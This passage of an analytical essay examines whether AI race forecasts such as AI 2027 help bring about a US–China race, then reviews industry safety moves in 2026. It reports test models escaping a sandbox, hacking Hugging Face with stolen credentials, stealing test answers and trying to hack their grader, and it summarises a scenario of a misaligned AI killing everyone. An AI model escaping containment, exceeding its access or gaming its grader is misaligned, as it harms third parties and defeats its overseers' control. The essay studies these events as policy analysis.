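Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). A passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If this is right, the forecast closely fits Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, because it starts out false.

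People can also use a race forecast without believing it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies invoke the race to fend off regulation. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A lobbyist who privately doubts that China is racing can still use such a warning to help defeat a safety law, so the second premise is stronger than it needs to be.

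### How sure a government has to be

A government that expects its rival to race might still hold back. In the stag-hunt version of the AI race, winning is worth W, losing −W, a catastrophe −D and no race at all zero, and q is the chance that whoever builds the AI loses control of it. Let r be the probability that a government gives to its rival racing. Suppose that if both race, each is equally likely to win and the chance of catastrophe is still q. (It would probably be higher.) The expected value of racing is then

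(1 − r)(1 − q)W − qD,

and the expected value of pausing is

−r[(1 − q)W + qD].

Racing is better when

r > 1 − (1 − q)W/(qD).

If a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the thresholds are:

| Chance of losing control (q) | The government races if r is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 15% | 37% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 30% | 74% |
| 50% | 89% |

A race forecast raises r, while a warning about the technology raises q. A government with q at 20% and r at 40% pauses. If it then reads a text that raises only r, to 70%, it races. If the same text also raises q to 30%, the value of r above which the government races rises to 74%, so it still pauses. When q is between the extremes, either "both will race" or "both will pause" can come true if both governments believe it.

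*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, the two best-known race forecasts of recent years, each contain both messages. Their effect on a reader depends on which message the reader takes more seriously.

### Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" to AGI and believed that the survival of the free world depended on beating the party. He wanted America to spend a trillion dollars on data centres and power supply, and predicted that the US government would have its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

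Aschenbrenner used his worry about losing control of AI as a reason to race. He argued that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could "cash in" part of it at the critical moment and spend the time on alignment. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this depends on several doubtful assumptions. China would have to let America reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accept American terms or be easy to disarm. The American government would also have to want to spend its lead on safety. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

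In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner could have influenced the recommendation, and he and the commissioners both thought that America had to be first. But their shared comparison with the Manhattan Project is weak evidence of a link, because others had been making it for years. Altman used it when he proposed OpenAI to Musk in 2015. Transformer reports that he used it again in 2017, when he told American intelligence officials that China had already started such a project for AGI and that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2023 Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, called in *Politico* for a Manhattan Project for AI safety.

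The commissioners had other possible sources for the idea. One of them, Jacob Helberg, advised Alex Karp, the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, who has argued that America must "dominate" AI. A reference to Aschenbrenner in the Commission's working papers, or a commissioner's account of where the idea came from, would be much better evidence than the dates.

The Commission only advises Congress, so its recommendation supports the second premise more than the third. Aschenbrenner's forecast is more clearly connected to his own later conduct. He started a hedge fund named after the essays. According to Transformer, the fund now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Investing in industries that one expects to boom helps them grow, although $1.5 billion is very little compared with what the large AI companies spend.

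### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival:

- In mid-2026 the Chinese government wakes up to AGI and gathers the country's AI research around DeepCent.
- In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model.
- By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Its staff find signs that it is misaligned, meaning that it has goals of its own.
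- A small oversight committee then votes on whether to slow down, with China only months behind.

The story has two endings. In "Race", the committee votes to keep going, and the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In "Slowdown", it votes to slow down, OpenBrain gets its AI under control just in time, and the Americans make a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence that has betrayed its makers. China doesn't pause in either ending. A reader who believes the whole story will therefore raise both q and r.

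In a footnote, Kokotajlo and his co-authors deny that they are trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". But publishing a prediction can help make it come true even when its author hopes it won't.

Saffron Huang, who works on the effects of AI on society, made the best-known criticism of this kind. She wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately, as *AI 2027* did, was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argued that its writers' credentials and smooth narrative made the future they described look inevitable, and that they had buried their hope of avoiding it in a footnote. *AI 2027* presented one path, which she thought readers would remember, even though its writers admitted that almost any other would fit within their error bars. She wanted them to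 show where people could still change the outcome. A friend of hers in AI safety had found the scenario depressing.

Her interviewer, Jessica, drawing on war games, added that officials who start by assuming a rival country wants to escalate can read almost anything it does as escalation, and their response may then cause real escalation. This makes the fourth premise more plausible. A new Chinese data centre could be for AGI research or for running shopping apps, and someone who has just read about DeepCent is more likely to suspect AGI research.

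Kokotajlo replied to Huang on Twitter. As she recalls it, he made three points:

- He and his co-authors didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, but didn't expect to have that much influence.
- They would publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, and these would make more sense once people understood where the world was heading by default.
- There were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to pull strings.

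The first point has not held up well. In its round-up of reactions to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project reported almost a million visitors to the website within a few weeks, and the Vice President of the United States soon said that he had read it. Huang accepted some of the second point but asked why they hadn't waited and published everything together. Kokotajlo's co-author Thomas Larsen and others published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026, 15 months after the scenario. I think the third point is the strongest, because a private briefing to officials could just as easily have contributed to a race, and outsiders could not have criticised it.

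### What Vance took from it

In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance appeared on the podcast of *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Vance said that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo, an earlier guest. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He wondered whether China would pause too and, if it didn't, whether Americans might end up "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

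In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a debate on the LessWrong forum, the critic SE Gyges argued that the AI 2027 scenario had failed completely if it was meant to make someone like Vance take a pause seriously. Most of the plot is a thriller about beating China, and only the American AI might turn out safe, so a reader can easily conclude that AI safety and American victory are the same thing. One commenter replied that getting a vice president to treat a pause as even conceivable was an immensely good result for any single piece of writing. Washington had been competing with China for over a decade, the commenter said, and usually responded to any new technology by insisting that America had to win. Gyges answered that if policymakers had to choose between a pause and beating China, they would choose beating China every time.

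Deciding between them would require knowing what Vance would have said without reading *AI 2027*. A rough comparison is his speech at a summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, when he said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". So the scenario didn't give him the idea of a race, and "I don't know" is if anything a softer answer than his speech. But a summit and a friendly podcast call for different tones, and Douthat had asked him about a case in which AI was already escaping control.

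His answer shows that his main concerns were r, the chance that China would keep going, and living under a Chinese AI. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government doesn't control its AI either.

### Chinese readers

*AI 2027* can speed China up only if people there hear about it. Soon after its release, researchers searched Chinese news sites, forums, video platforms, microblogs and personal blogs for coverage, partly with an AI research tool. They concentrated on 4 to 7 April 2025 and analysed nine items: one news article, one forum thread, two videos and five blog posts.

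The news article appeared on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and on The Paper, a news outlet in Shanghai. It gave a timeline of the scenario that included the loss of human control at the end of 2027 but left out everything about China. Several other items had similar gaps. Someone posted a Chinese-subtitled version of the start of a long interview with Kokotajlo and his co-author Scott Alexander, but not the later part on the race with China. The blog post that followed the plot most faithfully called it science fiction, and had 24 views two weeks later.

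The main exception was a thread with over 155,000 views on the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Many commenters discussed the race openly and complained that the authors had made China the villain. A few said that their government should be more hawkish towards the United States. Critics of race forecasts fear this reaction, though here it was on a very small scale and came from people who don't make policy.

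In some of the coverage, then, Chinese readers read about the danger but not the race. That would raise q and leave r unchanged, roughly the opposite of what critics think happened in Washington.

The study is much weaker evidence about Chinese decision makers. Officials can read the original, and the website was accessible in China without special software. It isn't publicly known whether the news article's author, an editor or a censor removed the passages about China. The researchers suggested that the government might have blocked the site if it regarded AGI as a national security priority, but censors may have ignored the site because so few people were reading it. The study also covers only nine items from four days, so it can't show what anyone in Beijing thought later.

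Government plans are better evidence. China's AI+ Initiative, its main plan for using AI across the economy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. Officials had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Yi-Ling Liu, who wrote the Transformer article, has also written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so their accounts are not independent. However, the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a trillion-yuan investment announced by the Bank of China and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to America. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did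 not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

If they are right, the fourth premise has not yet come true. American officials believe in the race and act on it, but the Chinese government hasn't clearly responded in kind. A remark reported in Transformer hints at how that could change. At a conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant complained about the new American AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and said it had become very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

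### Moore's law and the missile gap

Forecasts have driven technology before. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling every year. He expected this to continue, though he later changed the period to two years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how the industry turned his observation into a target in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. By 1994 the American chipmakers' association was using it as the baseline for a shared technology roadmap, which helped companies, investors and governments plan together. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the predicted pace.

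The second and third premises were true of chipmakers, who believed the forecast and each kept up the pace because they expected the others to. But Moore's remark doesn't show how much slower chips would have improved without his law. Chips had been improving quickly before he noticed, and no forecast could have made the doubling continue if physics had not allowed it. A widely believed forecast of AGI by 2030 could similarly bring in money and researchers sooner, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, but it can't remove a technical obstacle that money and researchers can't overcome.

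In the missile gap of the 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. This case is closer to AI because it involved a hostile rival whose work was secret. Newspapers printed alarming estimates, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the United States kept building missiles even after it learned in 1961 that the estimates were wrong.

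The Soviet Union then built up too, and by about 1970 it had more long-range missiles than the United States. The huge Soviet force that the Air Force had feared now existed, about a decade late. The mistaken estimate cannot fully explain this, because the Soviet leadership had other reasons to build, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. But the American build-up must have made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue that a few missiles were enough.

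Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap within a few years. A mistaken belief about a rival's AI could last longer because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count planes or missiles. Some forecasters do correct themselves. By early 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. But a correction doesn't cancel what people have already started to build, as was the case with the missiles.

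### Would the race have happened without the forecasts?

Washington was worried about Chinese AI long before *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027*, so at most the two texts intensified a rivalry that was already under way. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. In a 2026 paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers.

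This reply leaves open whether the wider body of AI forecasts helped to cause a race. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got it first would have a lasting advantage. All three were familiar from the literature on AI risk. Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the chip restrictions, had studied existential risk at Oxford.

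The change of president in 2025 partly tests whether talk of a race depends on the forecast that AGI is near. Several of Donald Trump's advisers rejected that forecast. Sriram Krishnan called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Yet the administration talked about winning even more than the previous one had. Winning now meant getting the world to use American technology, and the administration loosened some of the chip restrictions. So officials can believe in a race without a forecast of AGI, but the forecast seems to affect what they think the race is for. A contest to sell chips is probably less dangerous than a contest to build superintelligence first.

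Other defenders of the forecasts point to the risks of not making them. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and on this view governments should prepare for AGI in the same way. An unprepared government might panic when AGI arrived and race harder than one that had spent years thinking about it. If people who worry about safety kept quiet, companies that want contracts and light regulation would still talk about China.

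I find this a convincing defence of publishing forecasts about what AI will be able to do and how dangerous it may be. It is a weaker defence of predicting that a particular rival will refuse to pause. Governments need to prepare for that possibility, but predicting it raises r more than any other part of the forecast does, and it is the prediction for which the evidence from China is weakest.

The most hopeful reply is that a frightening story about a race can persuade people to avoid one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives this some logical support. The usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But a rival that cares about survival then has good reason to attack before it loses. The same assumptions also make it more likely that someone loses control of the AI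 or that the winner stops being a democracy. Anyone who accepts the assumptions should therefore want to stop the race, unless they overlook the dangers that follow from them.

People may accept half of it, though. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was losing to a rival, much as some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red". In the stag hunt, this corresponds to a very large W. If a catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, a government that puts the chance of losing control at 30% will race even if it is certain its rival would pause.

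To motivate an agreement, a forecast has to persuade readers that the race is dangerous and that the other side might stop. *AI 2027* made the danger vivid, but China races in both of its endings. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rendall and colleagues list among proposals to restrict the development of superintelligence, at least gives readers an alternative to racing.

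## What developers did after the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, the month *AI 2040: Plan A* appeared, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI developers signed a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It says there is "a real risk" that AI will soon improve faster than anyone can understand or control, because AI systems will be doing the research. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow the pace of that research. The signers included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

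Several more warnings followed, and by December two of the companies had changed some of their plans.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a way to pause AI worldwide |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped from a test and hacked other companies |
| 28 July | *Pacing the Frontier* |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns from Anthropic; Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10% |
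| 12 September | Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| By 16 September | Altman and Musk agree with him; OpenAI puts off its share sale |
| October | Anthropic agrees to an outside assessment |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay, announcing a delay in training |

### The breach and the statement

*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the incident whose disclosure in July alarmed the industry. OpenAI was testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, on cybersecurity problems in a sealed environment. The models found a previously unknown flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and stole the answers to the test. Hugging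 Face noticed and contained the break-in days before OpenAI realised that its own test was the cause.

A week later the statement came out. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved. By 2 August it had 1,324, as Willison (2026) noted. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* used staff numbers from LinkedIn and estimated that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind. Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was missing.

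The statement is a warning without a risk estimate, and it doesn't call for anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz thinks it won so many signatures partly because it makes no such call, says "pacing" instead of "pause", and doesn't explicitly mention extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI complained about these features. He said experts disagree about whether AI has a 2% to 20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it immediately.

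OpenAI and Anthropic themselves endorsed it, not just staff, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

### September

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra five weeks after the statement. On 6 September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later the company revealed that an unreleased model, stronger than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported all of this, along with Coxon's resignation on the day of the proof.

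In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger gave his estimate and said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. But he said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Other researchers had left frontier developers with similar warnings and reached far fewer people. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the figures:

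| Who left | Date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers had to improve their models more slowly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps:

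1. Each frontier developer lets a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with much the same access as employees. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess its models and training methods.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
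3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, since the other two need other people's consent.

Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. He added that the company didn't have to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that development needed to slow down (Trent, 2026, *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*), but agreeing did not require them to give anything up.

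### What Anthropic and OpenAI had done by December

Anthropic did more than it had promised in September. In October it agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, assess its models and safety practices. The following month Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that embedded evaluators had started work. The same essay announced several further steps, and each left a good deal unchanged:

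| Subject | What Anthropic did | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | let them into the company | management still decides what to train |
| AI that improves AI | will wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps to build later ones | older models go on helping |
| Next model | moved the start of pretraining from November to January | other research and development |
| Releases | paused general release of new frontier models and put off full internal use of one | sales of existing models |

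Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic delayed it by at least six weeks and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by January. Amodei, its chief executive, said the decision was not a response to a security incident. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

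Anthropic's delay is pacing in a fairly strict sense, because the company held back a model and spent the time on safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026). If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up nearly half of its lead. It probably gave up less, since the delay covers pretraining and not the rest of its research (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026). Researchers who spend those weeks finding better training methods may recover some of the lost time.

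The 14-day wait does very little to slow current progress. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the last. During the wait, staff do two weeks of work that the new model would have let them finish in 11.7 days, so the rule delays them by 2.3 days. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and a 75-day wait would delay them by 12.5. The rule matters more if AI starts to improve itself very quickly. If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 successive models a year, compared with six under a 60-day rule and four under a 90-day rule. Amodei describes the wait as a way to stop the process "accelerating out of control", and even 14 days is useful for that purpose.

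Anthropic could also reverse these measures, since none of them is legally binding. In February 2026 it rewrote its main safety policy to move away from hard commitments. Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. In November, METR found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

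OpenAI's largest response came right after the breach. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause model training, though Axios later described this as a pause in parts of its frontier work. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. But it released GPT-6 Astra six weeks after disclosing the breach. In September Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said the company still had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents, though he wanted one. OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails on the day of his second essay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

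### Did the warnings matter, or only the events?

Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about pacing, neither of them a warning. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks calls for a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

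That account should carry some weight, but people are not always good judges of their own reasons. The head of a company about to sell shares would also have been reluctant to say that a former employee's post had pushed him to act. The essay came out four days after the post. But Anthropic had been moving in this direction for months. On 4 June it advocated a pause on condition that well-resourced labs in several countries stopped too (Fortune, 2026), and Amodei signed the July statement. By 8 September he had accepted that the industry might need to slow down. On 12 September he added a promise to do something alone. A draft of that promise from August would show that Coxon's post did not cause it, while an email from 9 September proposing outside evaluators would suggest that the post did.

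OpenAI's case is clearer. It paused training and locked away the prototype because of what its models had done, so its decision can be explained without any outside warning.

The earlier resignations suggest that warnings alone achieved little. In 2024, Leike said much the same as Coxon, but to a far smaller audience and without a comparable response from the industry. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to the public mood. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in early 2026, and by September 77% of people in one survey were worried about higher electricity bills. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's 100 million views are not evidence that he was right.

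It may be a mistake to treat warnings and events as rival explanations. Consider some invented probabilities that a developer takes a costly safety step within six months:

| | No prominent warning | Prominent warning |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 2% | 5% |
| Incident | 20% | 45% |

Here a warning adds 3 points if there has been no incident and 25 points if there has. An incident alone adds 18 points. Together they add 43 points, 22 more than the sum of their separate effects. The apparent effect of warnings therefore depends on the period studied, from almost none in 2024 to large in the autumn of 2026.

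There is good reason to expect some combined effect. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, as Amodei admits, and a reader who had never heard of misalignment might have taken it for an ordinary security failure. Amodei saw a group of AI agents attacking targets nobody had given them and trying to hack the system that graded them. He reasoned that more capable agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He thought such a group might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, using a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

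That inference depends on ideas that people worried about AI had discussed for decades. Amodei had argued about them with Yudkowsky in 2013. The old warnings therefore probably helped turn a minor incident into a reason for slowing down. Anyone who blames those warnings for the founding of OpenAI should also count this among their benefits.

Coxon's post most likely affected when developers responded and how publicly. It made silence awkward for Anthropic just before its share sale, and it gave Altman and Musk a reason to answer Amodei within days. It probably had less influence on the training delay, because Anthropic announced the delay almost 12 weeks later and it fits concerns Amodei had already described.

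### Whether the statement helped rivals to move together

John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge". In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Staff at each company may have worried privately for years, but with a public list of names, OpenAI's managers can see that Anthropic's chief executive is worried, and he can see that they know.

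This matters if the race resembles a stag hunt. In the earlier example with a 20% chance of losing control, a side races only if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to race. If the statement lowers its estimate from 60% to 50%, it stops racing, even though its view of the danger hasn't changed.

But the statement could also have raised the figure. It says each company is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow", and Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A manager could read this as a forecast that rivals will keep racing until governments step in. OpenAI released its most capable model five weeks later, which fits that reading better than Schulman's.

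Developers' actions are better evidence than their signatures. Anthropic offered to admit evaluators on 12 September, and within four days Altman had promised the same, as Schulman would have hoped. Amodei explains such imitation as a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and that it draws its rivals into both races.

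Evaluators might also make later cooperation easier, since in Fudenberg and Koh's model a developer can benefit from stopping first if its rival will notice quickly. Hiding a training run from evaluators who work inside the company is much harder than hiding it from competitors. This would help only if the evaluators told outsiders what they saw and rival companies believed them.

So far, the actions that developers have taken in common are those that put them at little competitive disadvantage. A developer gives up some secrecy by admitting evaluators, whereas a six-week delay makes it fall behind its rivals. If OpenAI or Google put off a training run because Anthropic had done so, that would be much stronger evidence that public statements help rivals to slow down together.

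Companies that had read forecasts issued the statement as a warning, and it changed at least one forecast in turn. Kokotajlo had published probabilities for several possible futures, and he raised those of the more hopeful ones, largely in response to the statement.

### Three suspicions about company warnings

Many people doubt that AI companies mean what they say about danger. In June, when Anthropic proposed a global way to slow AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The training delay is some evidence against this, since a company going at full speed would have started training in November.

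In October Scott Alexander answered three more specific suspicions in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). They are often run together, but they make different predictions:

| Suspicion | What the company wants | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | buyers and investors who think its product is powerful | investors pay more after a warning |
| Regulatory capture | rules that only large companies can meet | it asks for rules that protect it from competitors and lawsuits |
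| Distraction | less attention to present harms | people who hear about extinction worry less about those harms |

Alexander calls all three stories "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly stupid.

For the first point, he cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. He also names people who gave up money to speak, including Kokotajlo, who risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton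 and Yoshua Bengio, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, though he would have a financial reason to sound more worried if fear were good for business.

Alexander counts Hinton among those unaffiliated with a big company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023, so he is a weaker example than Alexander suggests. The survey doesn't depend on this example, though, and is hard to explain as marketing.

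For the second point, he cites Amodei's 2013 argument with Yudkowsky and a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, talked about getting AI developers to cooperate. That year Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of labs might prevent an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking, "How do we win?" Amodei was therefore asking for something like pacing nine years before his essay, when he had no company of his own to promote.

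This is strong evidence that Amodei believes what he says. It is less useful against a critic who accepts his sincerity but thinks he times his statements strategically.

#### Advertising

Trent writes that Anthropic already has a marketing department, and that "it is called 'existential risk'". The reasoning is that an AI capable of killing everyone must be capable of handling a company's paperwork. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that investors paid $81 billion for Anthropic shares in the largest share sale ever. The sale came little more than two months after Hubinger said the successors to Anthropic's products might kill everyone. The shares were up about 8% on the morning Amodei announced the training delay.

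This doesn't show that the warnings raised Anthropic's share price. The company's business was growing fast, and investors might have paid more without the talk of extinction. The shares had also fallen below their $83 offer price in the week before the essay. OpenAI's decision is harder to explain as advertising. If alarm increased demand for shares, September was a very good time to sell, but OpenAI postponed its sale and cited its safety work as the reason. Pausing new releases is also unlikely to promote a product unless customers are willing to wait.

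The prediction about investors is still unresolved, but the claim that the companies invented the danger to attract them does not fit the evidence. The evidence is consistent with a milder claim, that people who sincerely fear a technology may also notice that their fear makes it sound impressive.

#### Regulatory capture

Trent also says that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". A company that asks for licences, audits and speed limits may be asking for rules that it can afford to follow but its smaller rivals can't.

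Under the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, complying with federal rules would give a developer no immunity from state law, and states would keep full authority to legislate unless Congress passed a strong law. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that it should not weaken companies' liability for harm. A company seeking protection would normally ask instead for a single national rule and a defence in court for anyone who follows it.

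OpenAI's reported lobbying also contradicts the prediction. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A large company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would welcome such audits. If Bores is right, OpenAI warned about the danger in public while resisting rules against it, which is a reason to distrust its promises but not a sign of regulatory capture.

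Karpf (2026) makes a better version of the objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. Karpf objects that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. The company was preparing its share sale and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. If everyone slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front and has less to fear from the others. Karpf therefore doesn't want the industry to police itself.

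On this account, a leader will ask for shared limits and avoid slowing down alone. Anthropic's conduct only partly fits. Its six-week delay was unilateral and reduced its lead. But it adopted a 14-day wait while recommending 60 to 90 days, which is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants a strict rule for everyone but would lose too much by following it alone. A company with no selfish motive might make the same choice, because a long wait by one developer could let a less careful one take the lead. Anthropic's behaviour doesn't show which explanation is right, so outsiders should decide on the limits whatever they think of Amodei's sincerity.

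#### Distraction

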